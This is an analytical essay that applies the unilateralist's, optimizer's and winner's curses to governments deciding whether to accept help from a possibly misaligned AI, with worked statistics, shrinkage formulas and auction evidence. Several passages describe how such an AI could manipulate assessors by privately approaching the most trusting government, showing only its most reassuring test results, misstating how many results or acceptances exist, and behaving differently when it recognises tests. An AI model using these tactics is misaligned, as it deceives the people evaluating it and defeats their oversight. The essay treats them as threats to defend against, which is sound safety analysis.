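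Most real cases would probably involve differences in both values and error. The faction most willing to accept tends to have an unusually low estimate of the danger and an unusually high threshold. If the eleven factions' thresholds vary as much in log-odds as their errors do, and the two are unrelated, the most willing faction underestimates the danger by about 1.1 standard deviations on average, compared with about 1.6 when all the thresholds are the same. Its high threshold accounts for the rest of its willingness. Differences in values therefore make the curse a smaller part of why a faction accepts, although they make acceptance more likely overall.

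Estimates can also differ because factions have seen different evidence. A low estimate that comes from inspecting the AI more closely only looks like the curse. But suppose each of the eleven governments has seen a different tenth of the test results. The one that happened to see the most reassuring tenth will have the lowest estimate, even if every government reasons perfectly. This is a true case of the curse, because missing evidence is a source of error like any other when a faction's estimate is compared with that of an ideal forecaster who has all the evidence.

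In principle, the factions could separate these explanations by stating their estimates and thresholds and then exchanging evidence. If their estimates were the same from the start, they disagreed about values, and if their estimates converge after the exchange, they disagreed because they had different evidence. Any remaining gap must come from how they interpret the evidence, and at least one of them is wrong. The forecasting tournament suggests that this gap can be large, though its questions were about a much more distant future than a decision about one AI would be.

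Governments would have reasons not to go through with this. A leader who wants the AI's help for personal gain would rather claim a low estimate of the danger than admit to a high threshold for accepting it. Wanting the help may also lower the estimate itself, in which case the leader's values cause the error and the two are very hard to separate.

### When factions share part of their error

The effect of shared error is easy to add to the eleven-faction example. Each faction's error, in standard deviations, becomes

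error = √ρ × shared part + √(1 − ρ) × own part

The shared part is one random number common to every faction, such as the effect of a misleading test that they all relied on. Each faction's own part is a separate random number. These numbers all have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The square roots keep the typical size of an error the same for every value of *ρ*, the correlation between any two factions' errors. The factions share no error at *ρ* = 0 and all make the same error at *ρ* = 1.

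The true risk is still 10% and the threshold 3%, so each faction wrongly accepts the AI 10% of the time in every row of this table.

| Correlation between errors (*ρ*) | Lowest of eleven estimates, in standard deviations below the factions' average | Chance that at least one faction wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.59 | 69% |
| 0.25 | 1.37 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 42% |
| 0.75 | 0.79 | 30% |
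| 1 | 0 | 10% |

The curse weakens slowly as the correlation between the factions' errors rises. At *ρ* = 0.5, eleven factions are about as likely to produce a wrong acceptance as five independent ones. Even when they share three quarters of the variance in their errors, they are three times as likely to produce one as a single faction. At *ρ* = 1, they all accept or all refuse, so the chance is the same as with one faction.

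Shared error weakens the curse, but it also makes agreement less informative. At *ρ* = 0.5, if the shared part of the error is one standard deviation too low, a typical faction puts the 10% risk at about 5%, and at least one of the eleven accepts 92% of the time. If the shared part is one standard deviation too high, a typical faction puts the risk at about 18%, and at least one accepts only 3% of the time. The factions can't tell which case they are in by comparing estimates, because the spread of the estimates is the same in both.

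Voting doesn't remove the shared error either. If all eleven factions acted on the average of their log-odds estimates, they would almost never wrongly accept the AI at *ρ* = 0, but they would do so about 4% of the time at *ρ* = 0.5. Adding more factions would hardly lower that rate. A different kind of evidence would help, such as a test that doesn't depend on the AI being unaware of it.

The value of *ρ* for real governments is unknown. The METR review of misalignment suggests that it could be high when one assessor works from another's document, and the clumps in Field's survey suggest that it would be higher between governments with similar advisers. The surveys can't be used to estimate it, because they can't detect shared error. A single value is also a simplification, because governments that use the same tests and experts might have a correlation of 0.8 with each other and almost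 none with a rival bloc. Each bloc would then behave a little like a single faction.

### An AI that chooses whom to approach and what to show

Unlike a volcano, an AI that is trying to be accepted can act to change estimates of how safe it is. In the scenario, Agent-4 decides which leaders to contact and what to tell them, so the errors in their estimates need not average zero.

The chance of a wrong acceptance is 69% whether the AI makes an open offer to all eleven factions or identifies the one that trusts it most and approaches only that one, because the lowest estimate decides the outcome either way. If the AI picked a faction at random, the chance would be only 10%. With some skill at judging which factions trust it, the chance would be somewhere in between.

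A private approach does have other advantages for the AI. The ten factions that would have refused never hear of the offer, so they can't warn anyone. The faction that hears it may believe it is the only one being considered, although the AI has in effect selected it from eleven for its low estimate. The AI can also choose a faction that badly needs its help and so also has a high threshold.

It is more dangerous for the AI to choose which evidence a faction sees. Suppose a single faction judges the AI by one test result, which is as noisy as a faction's estimate in the earlier example. The AI has five such results, with independent errors, and shows the faction only the most reassuring one. If the faction takes that result at face value, it will on average put the 10% risk at about 3.4%, and it will wrongly accept the AI 41% of the time. These figures are the same as for the lowest estimate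 among five independent factions, because in both cases the lowest of five independent estimates decides the outcome. If the AI had twenty results to choose from, the faction would typically put the risk at 1.7%.

More evidence normally improves an estimate, but here it makes the estimate worse because the AI has more results to choose from when deciding what to show. If it has five separate results to choose from for each of eleven factions, 55 in total, at least one faction wrongly accepts more than 99% of the time, even if every result it shows is genuine.

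A faction that knows it has seen the best of five results can allow for that, and it can treat anything the AI leaves out as probably unfavorable. But it has to know how many results exist, and the AI has no reason to be honest about the number. The faction is better protected if it chooses the tests itself, as an auditor picks which invoices to inspect. That works only as long as the AI can't distinguish the tests from ordinary work, because otherwise it can still control the evidence by choosing how to behave.

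## Correcting an estimate that was chosen for being the best: the optimizer's curse

An AI can make itself look safer by showing a faction only its most reassuring test results. A faction can mislead itself in a similar way when it estimates the value of several courses of action and picks the one that looks best, because it will tend to pick one it has overestimated.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this problem and proposed a correction that a decision maker can apply alone. The correction works well when one judge compares many options, but it helps much less when many factions judge one AI.

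### One judge, several options

Smith and Winkler consider a decision maker who has an unbiased estimate of each option's true value, which is the value she would find if she had unlimited time and money to work it out. If she picked an option at random, she would on average get what she expected. But she picks the option with the highest estimate, and an option can rank highest because its value was overestimated. So on average she gets less than she expected.

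In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and the errors in the estimates are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the decision maker should expect to be disappointed by 0.85 standard deviations. The expected disappointment is 0.56 with two options and 1.54 with ten.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the expected disappointment is never negative. The chosen option has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is at most as high. Disappointment, the estimate minus the true value, is therefore at least as large for the chosen option as for the best one. For the best option it averages zero, because the estimates are unbiased, so for the chosen option it must average zero or more.

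She can be disappointed without having chosen badly. If all three options are worth the same, she loses nothing whichever one she picks. Gelman (2026), in a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse is over-optimism about the value of the chosen option, which may still be the best one available.

Smith and Winkler also considered options with different true values of −1, 0 and 1. They originally reported an expected disappointment of 0.22, but their simulation contained an error, and their *Correction* (2007) gives 0.54. When the options are two standard deviations apart instead of one, the correct figure is 0.21, not 0.05. The curse therefore fades much more slowly than the original paper suggested as one option becomes clearly better than the rest. The old figures still circulate, including in Ben-Haim's notes.

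The decision maker picks the best of these three options 73% of the time when they are one standard deviation apart and 92% of the time when they are two apart. The 2006 paper's percentages are correct.

### When both curses apply

The unilateralist's curse follows the same arithmetic as the optimizer's curse, but with many judges of one option instead of one judge of many options. If one government estimates eleven equally good options, or eleven governments estimate one option, the highest estimate is on average 1.59 standard deviations too high. But the single government can see all eleven estimates and knows how many there were, while each of the eleven governments sees only its own.

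A faction at war could face both curses, because it has to choose between accepting the AI's help, fighting on and negotiating. If all three options were worth the same, each faction would overestimate its favourite by 0.85 standard deviations on average. The most optimistic of eleven factions would overestimate its favourite by about 2.1 standard deviations, because that estimate is the highest of 33. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) quotes a similar textbook figure of around two standard deviations for 30 choices.

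However, the option a faction favours may not be accepting the AI, and the other two options don't expose every faction to the same danger. In a more useful case, fighting on and negotiating are equally good and accepting is 1.28 standard deviations worse, the same gap as in the original eleven-faction example. The table shows how often factions wrongly accept in this case if all the errors are independent and have the same standard deviation.

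| What the faction compares with accepting | Chance that a given faction wrongly accepts | Chance that at least one of eleven does |
|---|---|---|
| An alternative whose value it knows exactly | 10% | 69% |
| Fighting on, with an estimated value | 18% | 89% |
| Fighting on and negotiating, both with estimated values | 8% | 58% |

A faction makes more mistakes when it has to guess the value of fighting on than when it knows it. Adding negotiation as a second alternative reduces these mistakes, partly because the faction tends to overestimate whichever alternative looks better, which makes trusting the AI less tempting. The optimizer's curse can therefore offset some of the unilateralist's curse. Making negotiation a real possibility could protect everyone, even if negotiating is no better than fighting on.

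In the third case, a faction that accepts has on average overestimated the value of accepting by about 1.5 standard deviations and underestimated each alternative by about 0.7. Its mistake may therefore be more about its own prospects than about the AI. For example, a government that is too pessimistic about its war could accept even if it judges the AI's danger correctly.

These figures would change if the estimates shared errors. A government that overrates its army will probably overrate both the value of fighting on and the terms it could negotiate. Smith and Winkler show that positively correlated errors reduce the expected disappointment. In the table's third case, such errors would also make the two alternatives act more like a single alternative, so negotiation would offer less protection.

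The AI could also add dangerous options to the list, such as separate offers of help with logistics, codebreaking and drone targeting. If the factions' errors about the three offers were independent, this would have the same effect as repeating a single offer three times. The real effect would be smaller, because much of the danger comes from the AI itself, so a faction that is wrong about one offer will probably be wrong about the others.

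### Shrinking the estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat an estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with what the decision maker would have expected beforehand. They call this "disciplined skepticism". When both the errors and the true values follow bell curves, the corrected estimate is a weighted average:

corrected estimate = *w* × estimate + (1 − *w*) × prior mean

*w* = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

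The prior mean is the value the faction would expect from an offer of this kind before looking at its evidence about this particular one. The variance is the square of the standard deviation. If the errors are large compared with the real differences between offers, *w* is small and the correction, called shrinkage, pulls the estimate close to the prior mean.

In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2026) works through an example with charities whose true effects have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. If the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 50, the weight *w* is 0.8, so an estimate of 250 lives shrinks to 200. For more speculative charities, whose errors have a standard deviation of 200, *w* is only 0.2.

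If every option has the same *w* and the same prior mean, shrinkage lowers the high estimates but leaves the ranking unchanged. The ranking can change when some estimates are noisier than others. titotal simulated 15 well-measured charities and 15 speculative ones that were no better on average. The charity with the highest raw estimate was speculative 93% of the time, and that choice was usually wrong. After shrinkage, a well-measured charity came first 90% of the time, and the choice between the two types was right about three quarters of the time.

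Accepting help from an unfamiliar AI is probably the speculative option for most governments. Suppose a government estimates that accepting is worth 10 and fighting on is worth 4, and it uses titotal's weights and a prior mean of zero. Accepting shrinks to 2 and fighting on to 3.2, so the government should fight on. But *w* depends on the spread of true values relative to the spread of errors, not just on the size of the errors. An AI's help might be worth far more than any ordinary option, or do far more harm. If its true value is four times as uncertain beforehand as that of fighting on, and the errors are also four times as large, the two estimates should get the same weight.

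### Two priors, two different results

To see how shrinkage affects a single offer, we can measure the value of accepting relative to refusing, so that a faction accepts when the value is above zero. If the true values and the errors have the same variance, *w* is one half.

If the prior mean is 0, shrinkage halves the estimate, so +0.8 becomes +0.4 and −0.6 becomes −0.3. The sign never changes, so no decision changes. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, as in Bostrom and colleagues' example, at least one of eleven factions wrongly accepts 85% of the time with or without the correction. The correction lowers the accepting faction's expectations but doesn't reduce the danger to the others.

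If the prior mean is −1, the corrected estimate is half the original estimate, minus 0.5, so it is above zero only when the original estimate is above +1. With this correction, a given faction wrongly accepts 2.3% of the time instead of 15.9%, and the chance that at least one of eleven does so falls from 85% to 22%.

The extra caution does little harm in this example. If the true value is +1, each faction accepts half the time instead of 84% of the time, but the opportunity is missed only if all eleven decline, which happens once in 2,048 cases.

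For other priors, a faction should accept only if its original estimate exceeds

−prior mean × (variance of errors / variance of true values)

The table gives this bar for a few cases, measured in standard deviations of the true values.

| Prior mean | Bar when the two variances are equal | Bar when the errors have four times the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | 4 |
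| −2 | 2 | 8 |

A faction with a prior mean of zero accepts any positive estimate, however poor its evidence. If its prior mean is negative, it needs a much higher estimate to accept when its evidence is worse. So the correction protects the other factions only if the faction applying it already expects accepting help from such an AI to do more harm than good.

### One judge can see the other estimates

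With a suitable prior, shrinkage solves the optimizer's curse for a single judge. She doesn't need to make a further deduction for having chosen the option with the highest of eleven estimates. She already has all eleven, so she learns nothing new from seeing which is highest.

A faction, by contrast, sees only its own estimate. Suppose it estimates the value of accepting at +1 and shrinks this to +0.5, using a prior with mean zero and the same variance as the estimate's error. The other ten factions' estimates, before shrinking, are −0.5 each. A judge who could see all eleven estimates would get a corrected estimate of −0.33 and refuse, because the eleven add up to −4 and the prior counts as a twelfth estimate of zero. The faction has applied the formula correctly, but to only one of the eleven estimates.

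The faction's shrunk estimate of +0.5 is also right on average across all the cases where its original estimate is +1. But it isn't right on average across the cases where every other faction has refused, because those refusals are further evidence that shrinkage doesn't account for.

Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, draw a similar distinction for experiments at Meta. If Meta tests many product changes and launches those that do well, shrinkage is enough to correct the estimated effects of the launched changes. If it tests one change several times and looks only at the tests that the change passed, it also has to correct for leaving out the failures. The factions resemble the second case because they test one AI eleven times, and a single pass is enough for someone to accept it.

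### Where the prior comes from

Meta can base its prior on a long record of past experiments, but no government has a record of accepting help from AIs that might want to take over. Chris Smith, who used to work on cost-effectiveness estimates at the charity recommender GiveWell, raises the same problem for charities in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). Muehlhauser had called the Bayesian solution "rather straightforward". Smith replies that it works well with plenty of data on past estimates and how they turned out, but that people choosing between novel causes rarely have such data.

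Smith calls the solution a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's term for replacing a hard problem with a simple method that needs something nobody has. Here the formula is simple, but it needs a prior that nobody has. People can always invent one, but Smith doubts that it would mean much. When he tries to estimate the chance that someone will develop whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer) in his lifetime, he starts at 1 in 10,000, moves to 1 in 100 and settles on 1 in 1,000 as a compromise. A prior for an unprecedented AI could easily be as arbitrary, and moving its mean from 0 to −1 would change the decision for any estimate between 0 and 1.

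*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that shrinkage removes the disappointment only if the decision maker's prior matches the distribution of true values. Someone who knows little will tend to use a prior that is too wide, and will then correct too little. For example, suppose the prior mean is zero and the variance of the true values equals the error variance. A faction that assumes the true values have four times that variance will shrink an estimate of 2 to 1.6, when it should shrink it to 1. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's*, likewise finds that Bayesian conclusions about selected results depend to a "disturbing" degree on how the statistician specifies the prior.

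An extreme example is titotal's *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (2026). It models a researcher who ranks 100 possible threats to humanity using estimates that are typically wrong by a factor of up to a hundred in either direction. The model assumes that small threats are far more common than large ones. The researcher overestimates the top threat by a median factor of about 60,000. The optimizer's curse here exaggerates danger, so factions that started worrying about an AI because it topped such a list might be too cautious. But the size of the effect depends on assuming that serious threats are very rare, and titotal acknowledges that there is no data on how often human extinction happens.

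One reply to Chris Smith is that a faction can't avoid the problem by refusing to choose a prior. Taking an estimate at face value means setting *w* to 1, which assumes that the true value could be almost anything. That is a strange assumption about an offer the faction already distrusts. Smith himself thinks the curse is most worrying when uncertainty is large and poorly understood, so his objection doesn't support using the uncorrected estimate.

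A faction can also try several priors and see whether its decision changes. With equal variances, an estimate of +1.5 justifies accepting for any prior mean above −1.5. If the faction's advisers all suggest prior means between −0.5 and −1, they don't need to agree on one. If some suggest −3, their disagreement affects the decision, and they can argue about the prior instead of the test results. Smith similarly suggests preferring options that look good under several different models.

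Ben-Haim, who also asks where the prior is supposed to come from, describes a method that does without one. A decision maker first sets the worst outcome she could accept, then picks the option whose estimate could be furthest off without the result falling below that minimum. In a simple version, an option's robustness is

(estimate − minimum acceptable value) / typical size of the error

Suppose fighting on has an estimated value of 2 with a typical error of 1, and accepting the AI has an estimated value of 5 with a typical error of 5. If the faction needs at least 0, fighting on has a robustness of 2 and accepting has only 1, so it should fight on. But if it is losing badly and needs at least 4 to survive, fighting on falls short even if the estimate is exactly right, and only accepting has any robustness. The method therefore leads a secure faction to be cautious and a desperate one to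 gamble. Someone still has to judge how large the errors are, which is hard for a new kind of AI.

The objection rules out calculating a precise corrected value for accepting an AI's help. But it is much weaker against the general advice that a faction that expects such offers to be bad should require a more favorable estimate when the evidence is poor than when the evidence is good.

### The best correction depends on the objective

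Even with good data, no single correction is best for every purpose. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compares methods for experiments in which a company tests several versions of something and adopts the winner. It distinguishes three quantities: how far the winner's estimate exceeds its true value, how far that estimate exceeds the true value of the best version, and the regret, which is how much the company loses by not adopting the best version. If the winner has an estimated value of 10 and a true value of 6, and the best version is worth 7, the three quantities are 4, 3 and 1. The regret always equals the first quantity minus the second.

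In their simulations, the uncorrected estimate kept regret lowest, because the company only needs to pick the right version and uses all its data to do so. Cross-fitting, which picks the winner with one part of the data and estimates its value with another, best predicted how well the winner would perform, unless the differences between versions were large. Corrections that reduce bias can also make estimates less precise, which matters when a company has to decide whether a new version beats the one it already uses.

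To decide how many safeguards to prepare after accepting an AI, a faction needs a good prediction of the danger. A faction deciding whether to accept is more like the company that already has a working version, since refusing is the default. But the paper's measure of regret counts only the chooser's losses, and a faction that wrongly accepts an AI endangers everyone else too. So the good results of uncorrected estimates in these experiments don't justify factions relying on them.

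The idea behind cross-fitting is still useful to a faction because it doesn't require a prior. A faction whose first assessment puts the risk below its threshold can commission a second, with new tests and different assessors, and accept only if both estimates are below the threshold. If the errors in the two assessments are independent, the luck that made the first estimate low doesn't carry over to the second. In the original example, with a true risk of 10% and a threshold of 3%, the chance that at least one of eleven factions wrongly accepts falls from 69% to about 11%. If the true risk were 2%, the chance that at least one faction accepts would still be more than 99%.

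The second assessment helps much less if it repeats the first one's errors, as it may if the AI recognises both as tests.

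## What a faction should infer from being the only one willing to accept

A faction that wants a second assessment of an AI may not need to commission one, because the other factions have already assessed the same AI. If the faction is the only one willing to accept, all the others have decided against accepting, which is evidence that shrinkage doesn't take into account.

A faction can allow for the others' refusals even before it knows about them. If one acceptance is enough to settle the outcome, a faction's choice matters only when every other faction has refused. It should therefore estimate the offer's value on the assumption that all the others have refused, and accept only if that value is still positive.

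The rule comes from auctions. A bid matters only if it wins, and a bidder who wins can infer that everyone else probably valued the prize less. A rational bidder therefore bids less than their first estimate suggests, which economists call bid shading. Bostrom and colleagues propose the same kind of adjustment for agents who could each act for a whole group.

### How much a refusal is worth

Bostrom and colleagues calculate the adjustment for a case where the value of acting has a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and each agent's estimate has an independent error with a variance of 1. A lone agent should act on any estimate above 0. With two agents, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and with four, only on an estimate above 1. If all the agents use the same threshold, these values give the group the best average result.

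To check the bar for two factions, suppose one of them has an estimate of exactly 0.54. The prior and the estimate are equally reliable, so shrinkage halves the estimate to +0.27. If the other faction has refused, its estimate must have been below 0.54. Taking that into account lowers the expected value by another 0.27, to zero, so the first faction gains nothing on average by accepting. In general, the bar *T* for two factions solves

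*T*/2 = 0.41 × φ(*T*/2.45) / Φ(*T*/2.45)

where φ and Φ are again the height of the bell curve and the area to its left. The left side is the shrunk estimate, and the right side is the amount by which the other faction's refusal lowers it.

A faction with an estimate of 1 should accept, because the offer is still worth +0.18 if the other faction has refused. A faction with an estimate of 0.4 would value the offer at +0.20 on its own evidence, but at −0.06 if the other had refused, so it should refuse too.

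For eleven factions, the same reasoning gives a bar of about 1.56. The table shows how often the factions make mistakes when they all accept any positive estimate and when they all use the higher bar.

| Factions | Bar | Someone accepts when the true value is −1, with a bar of 0 | The same, with the higher bar | Everyone refuses when the true value is +1, with the higher bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
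| 1 | 0 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 29% | 12% | 10% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 50% | 9% | 6% |
| 11 | 1.56 | 85% | 6% | 2% |

With the same prior, shrinkage alone left the 85% unchanged, but imagining the ten refusals cuts it to 6%.

Adding factions also makes them less likely to accept a bad offer or miss a good one, if they all use the right threshold for accepting. When an offer is good, one of many factions will probably have strong evidence for it, so each can decline when its own evidence is weaker without much risk that they all decline. This depends on strong evidence being reliable, as it is when errors follow a bell curve. If some factions occasionally make enormous errors, the faction that meets a high threshold may be one that has made such an error.

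### Why following your own evidence is not stable

What a faction can infer from a refusal depends on how the other factions decide, and they face the same problem. This is easier to see in a simpler model, based on Feddersen and Pesendorfer's 1998 analysis of juries that must be unanimous. Suppose that, before anyone has evidence, accepting an AI's help is equally likely to be good or bad for everyone. Each of fifteen factions then gets a private report, favourable or unfavourable, which is right 75% of the time, independently of the others. A faction wants someone to accept if accepting is more likely to be good than bad.

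A favourable report triples the odds that accepting is good, and an unfavourable one divides them by three. If every faction follows its report, one with a favourable report is decisive only when the other fourteen have unfavourable ones. In that case the odds that accepting is good are 3 × (1/3)¹⁴, or about 1 in 1.6 million, and the faction should refuse. So if everyone else follows their reports, a faction does better by ignoring its own favourable report. Following one's own report is therefore not an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies that nobody can improve on by changing only their own.

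Universal refusal isn't an equilibrium either. If the other fourteen factions would refuse regardless of their reports, their refusals provide no information about the AI. A faction with a favourable report then has only its own evidence, which puts the chance that accepting is good at 75%, so it should accept.

The stable answer, if every faction uses the same strategy, lies in between. Factions with unfavourable reports refuse, and those with favourable ones accept with some probability *a*. A given faction then refuses with probability 1 − 0.75*a* if accepting is good and 1 − 0.25*a* if it is bad. A faction with a favourable report is willing to do either when

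3 × [(1 − 0.75*a*) / (1 − 0.25*a*)]¹⁴ = 1

The solution is *a* = 14.5%, so a faction with a favourable report accepts about one time in seven. Each refusal by another faction lowers the odds by only 7.5%, and fourteen refusals together exactly cancel the favourable report.

Factions in this model randomize because their reports come in only two grades. A government is unlikely to choose between war and peace at random, but it doesn't have to if reports vary in strength. Factions can then accept only on the strongest reports, and the bars of 0.54 and 1 serve the same purpose.

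### What fifteen careful factions achieve

Bostrom and colleagues say that sufficiently rational agents can manage the curse without communicating. They therefore accept part of the objection that the curse affects only naive factions, since fully rational ones would not take their own evidence at face value. But factions that manage the curse can still make mistakes.

| How the fifteen factions decide | Someone accepts when accepting is bad | Nobody accepts when accepting is good |
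|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own report | 99% | almost never |
| Each uses the equilibrium strategy | 43% | 18% |
| One faction decides for all of them | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 2% | 2% |

The equilibrium strategy cuts the chance of a harmful acceptance by more than half. As the number of factions grows, that chance levels off at about 42% instead of approaching certainty. Yet the fifteen factions together are wrong 30% of the time on average, compared with 25% for any one of them deciding alone. A faction with a favourable report can't tell whether it is the only one or one of eleven. A vote does far better because it counts the reports.

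The 43% also reflects the 50% requirement, which treats a harmful acceptance and a missed opportunity as equally bad. When a mistake could be catastrophic, factions should want more confidence. If they need to be more than 70% sure that accepting is good, each one with a favourable report accepts only 3.5% of the time. The chance of a harmful acceptance falls to 12%, but the chance that every faction rejects a good offer is 67%. Naive factions would do as badly as before, since a favourable report leaves each of them 75% sure, which is enough to accept.

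### What a faction has to know

To use the rule, a faction needs to know how many others could accept. Suppose eleven factions can, but each thinks only one other can and uses the bar of 0.54. If the true value is −1, at least one wrongly accepts about 50% of the time, instead of 6%. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a government that hears from Agent-4 would struggle to judge this number, because not every country that gets the message can accept.

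The faction also needs to know how good the others' evidence is. Suppose one government has inspected the AI closely and has a favourable report that is right 90% of the time, while fourteen others have refused on the basis of news coverage that is right 55% of the time. If those fourteen judgments are independent, they outweigh the inspection, and the chance that accepting is good is only 35%. If all fourteen read the same article, they count as one weak report and the chance is 88%. So a well-informed faction should check whether many poorly informed ones made their mistakes independently before dismissing them.

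Some refusals have little to do with danger. In the scenario, America's closest allies may have turned Agent-4 down out of loyalty or fear, and a government that counted each refusal as an independent judgment of the AI would be too pessimistic. A refusal is stronger evidence of danger when it comes from a faction that desperately needs help, because that faction must have judged the danger to be very high.

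Finally, a faction has to know how the others reason. Suppose one of two factions naively accepts whenever its estimate is above 0. Its refusal then means that its estimate was negative, which is a worse sign than a refusal from a more cautious faction, so the other faction should use a bar of 0.84 instead of 0.54. But if the first faction expects this, it should set its own bar at about 0.41 rather than 0.54, because it learns less from a refusal by such a cautious faction. Both bars settle at 0.54 only if each faction carries this reasoning through and expects the other to do the same.

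Bostrom and colleagues conclude that this approach may typically be infeasible, because humans only roughly approximate ideal reasoners and the value of a real decision is rarely given as a single number. That seems right for the exact bars, but a cruder version is much easier. A government can ask its advisers what the ten others would have to be missing for accepting to be right, and refuse if they have no good answer.

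The rule also assumes that a single acceptance decides the outcome. If each acceptance instead added a separate share of danger, a faction's choice would matter whatever the others did, so it would have no reason to imagine that they had all refused. In the two-faction example, the bar would return to 0. Agent-4's case falls between these two. But a faction that has actually seen ten others refuse should take that into account whether or not its own choice is decisive, because their refusals are evidence about the AI.

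### Silent refusals and secret acceptances

If factions don't announce their refusals, a faction that hears nothing can't tell whether the others refused or never got the offer. Suppose it has a favourable report and five other factions are silent. If it knows that all five got the offer and followed their own reports, the chance that accepting is good is about 1%. If each of the five had only a 50% chance of getting the offer, the chance that accepting is good is 36%. The faction should refuse in both cases, but it could easily mistake silence for no evidence.

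An AI that approaches factions privately can exploit this by telling a government that no one else has received the offer, so the government seems to have no refusals to take into account. But if the AI chose that government because it is unusually trusting, the government should reason as though the more suspicious factions had already refused.

Other factions may have accepted in secret, so their silence is weaker evidence that they refused. In the basic model, this shouldn't affect a faction's decision. If another faction has already accepted, this one's choice changes nothing, so it can decide as if all the others had refused. For the same reason, it shouldn't be swayed by an AI's claim that other governments have already accepted. Secret acceptances do matter if each one adds danger or gives the accepting faction an advantage over its rivals.

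Even when factions refuse publicly, most of what they know stays hidden. A faction with a 3% threshold refuses whether it puts the risk at 4% or at 40%. *Rational Groupthink*, a theoretical paper from 2014, models agents who keep receiving private evidence and see what the others do, but not why. If the evidence follows a bell curve, a group of any size eventually makes mistakes more often than four agents who share their evidence. One reason is that an agent needs unusually strong evidence to depart from what the others are doing, so most of the weaker evidence against the consensus never shows up in anyone's actions.

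Refusals made one after another can be even weaker evidence. In the model with 75% accurate reports, suppose the first two factions each refuse because of an unfavourable report. The third should then refuse even if its own report is favourable, and so should every faction after it. Ten refusals in a row may therefore reflect only two factions' evidence. A faction would learn more from ten others that decided at the same time.

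### What bidders do in the laboratory

Most of the evidence on whether people make this adjustment comes from auctions. *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* (Kagel, 2003) reviews experiments in which the prize was worth the same to every bidder, and each bidder privately received an estimate within a known distance of that value. Bidders started with some cash, saw everyone's bids and estimates after each auction, and had to drop out if they lost all their money.

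Over their first nine auctions, inexperienced bidders lost an average of $2.57 per auction, while rational bidders would have made $1.90. About 41% went bankrupt. Overbidding was widespread, with 59% of all bids higher than the prize would have been worth, on average, to the bidder with the highest clue.

Bidders with some experience did much better in small groups. With three or four bidders, the winner made $4.32 on average, compared with $7.48 for rational bidders. With six or seven, the winner lost $0.54, when rational bidders would have made $4.82. The bidders bid more aggressively as the number of rivals rose, when they should have bid more cautiously. A government that hears many others are considering an AI's offer might make the same mistake and hurry to accept.

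Critics suggested that the bidders were gambling rationally, since they couldn't lose more than their starting cash. Kagel answers that almost all of them had enough cash to make overbidding a bad gamble, and that the curse also appears in experiments that largely remove this limit on losses. The objection may apply better to some governments than to these students, because a leader about to lose a war risks little more by gambling.

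Experience doesn't seem to teach people the principle. *The Winner's Curse*, a book by Thaler and the economist Alex Imas, describes a task in which a buyer bids for a company worth anything from $0 to $100 a share to its owner, with every value equally likely. The company is worth 50% more to the buyer. The owner knows the value and sells if the bid is at least that high. A bid of $60 loses money on average, even though the company is worth $75 to the buyer on average before the owner responds. The owner accepts only if the company is worth $60 or less, which means $30 on average, or $45 to the buyer. The buyer therefore loses an average of $15 when the owner accepts, and every other positive bid also loses money on average for the same reason.

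In one version, 69 business students played twenty times for money and saw the result each time. Only five learned to bid $1 or less, and the average bid rose slightly towards the end. *The Origin of the Winner's Curse* (2009) turned the task into a choice for one person, with no seller to outguess, and the curse persisted. People therefore seem to have trouble with the basic step of asking what they would learn if their bid succeeded, not just with predicting what others will do.

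Bidders do better when they can see others drop out. In some of Kagel's experiments, the price rose steadily and everyone could see when each bidder left. With seven inexperienced bidders, the winner lost $1.80 on average, compared with $3.75 in similar auctions with sealed bids. The bidders seemed to average their own clue with what they could infer from the prices at which others left, which doesn't require thinking about what winning implies. If governments are similar, they will learn more from refusals they can see than from those they have to imagine, which is a reason to make refusals public.

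Many bidders make part of the adjustment. *Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) models people who correctly predict how often others will take each action but underestimate how much those actions depend on what the others know. The model measures this error on a scale from 0, for a fully rational person, to 1, for someone who ignores the dependence completely. In the two-faction example, factions at 0.5 would use a bar of about 0.30, roughly halfway between the naive bar of 0 and the rational bar of 0.54.

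### Firms with more at stake

The idea of the winner's curse came from the oil industry. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, the oil company Arco once won every tract it bid on at a sale and was short of money for the next couple of years. It asked three employees, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, to keep this from happening again. In a 1971 paper, they blamed the curse for the poor returns companies had earned on offshore leases.

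Pacific Standard's *There's a Name for Why the Winners in an Auction Often Overpay* reports that the winning bids at one Alaskan lease sale totaled $900 million, while the second-highest bids totaled $370 million. Capen and his colleagues calculated that the winners could have bid a third less and still won four fifths of the leases they sought. This shows how much the companies' estimates differed, but not that the winners lost money, because the highest of several careful bids can also be far above the second.

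Economists were sceptical that large companies would keep making such a mistake. Kagel mentions a less innocent explanation, that talk of a curse could have helped the companies persuade one another to bid less. He also describes a 1987 study by Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau, which found that companies lost money on average on federal tracts that attracted seven or more bidders. Hendricks and his colleagues thought the companies probably allowed for the curse but expected fewer rivals, since most tracts drew fewer than six bids. If so, even experienced firms that understood the curse lost money because they underestimated the number of bidders. A faction that doesn't know how many others have received an AI's offer could make the same mistake.

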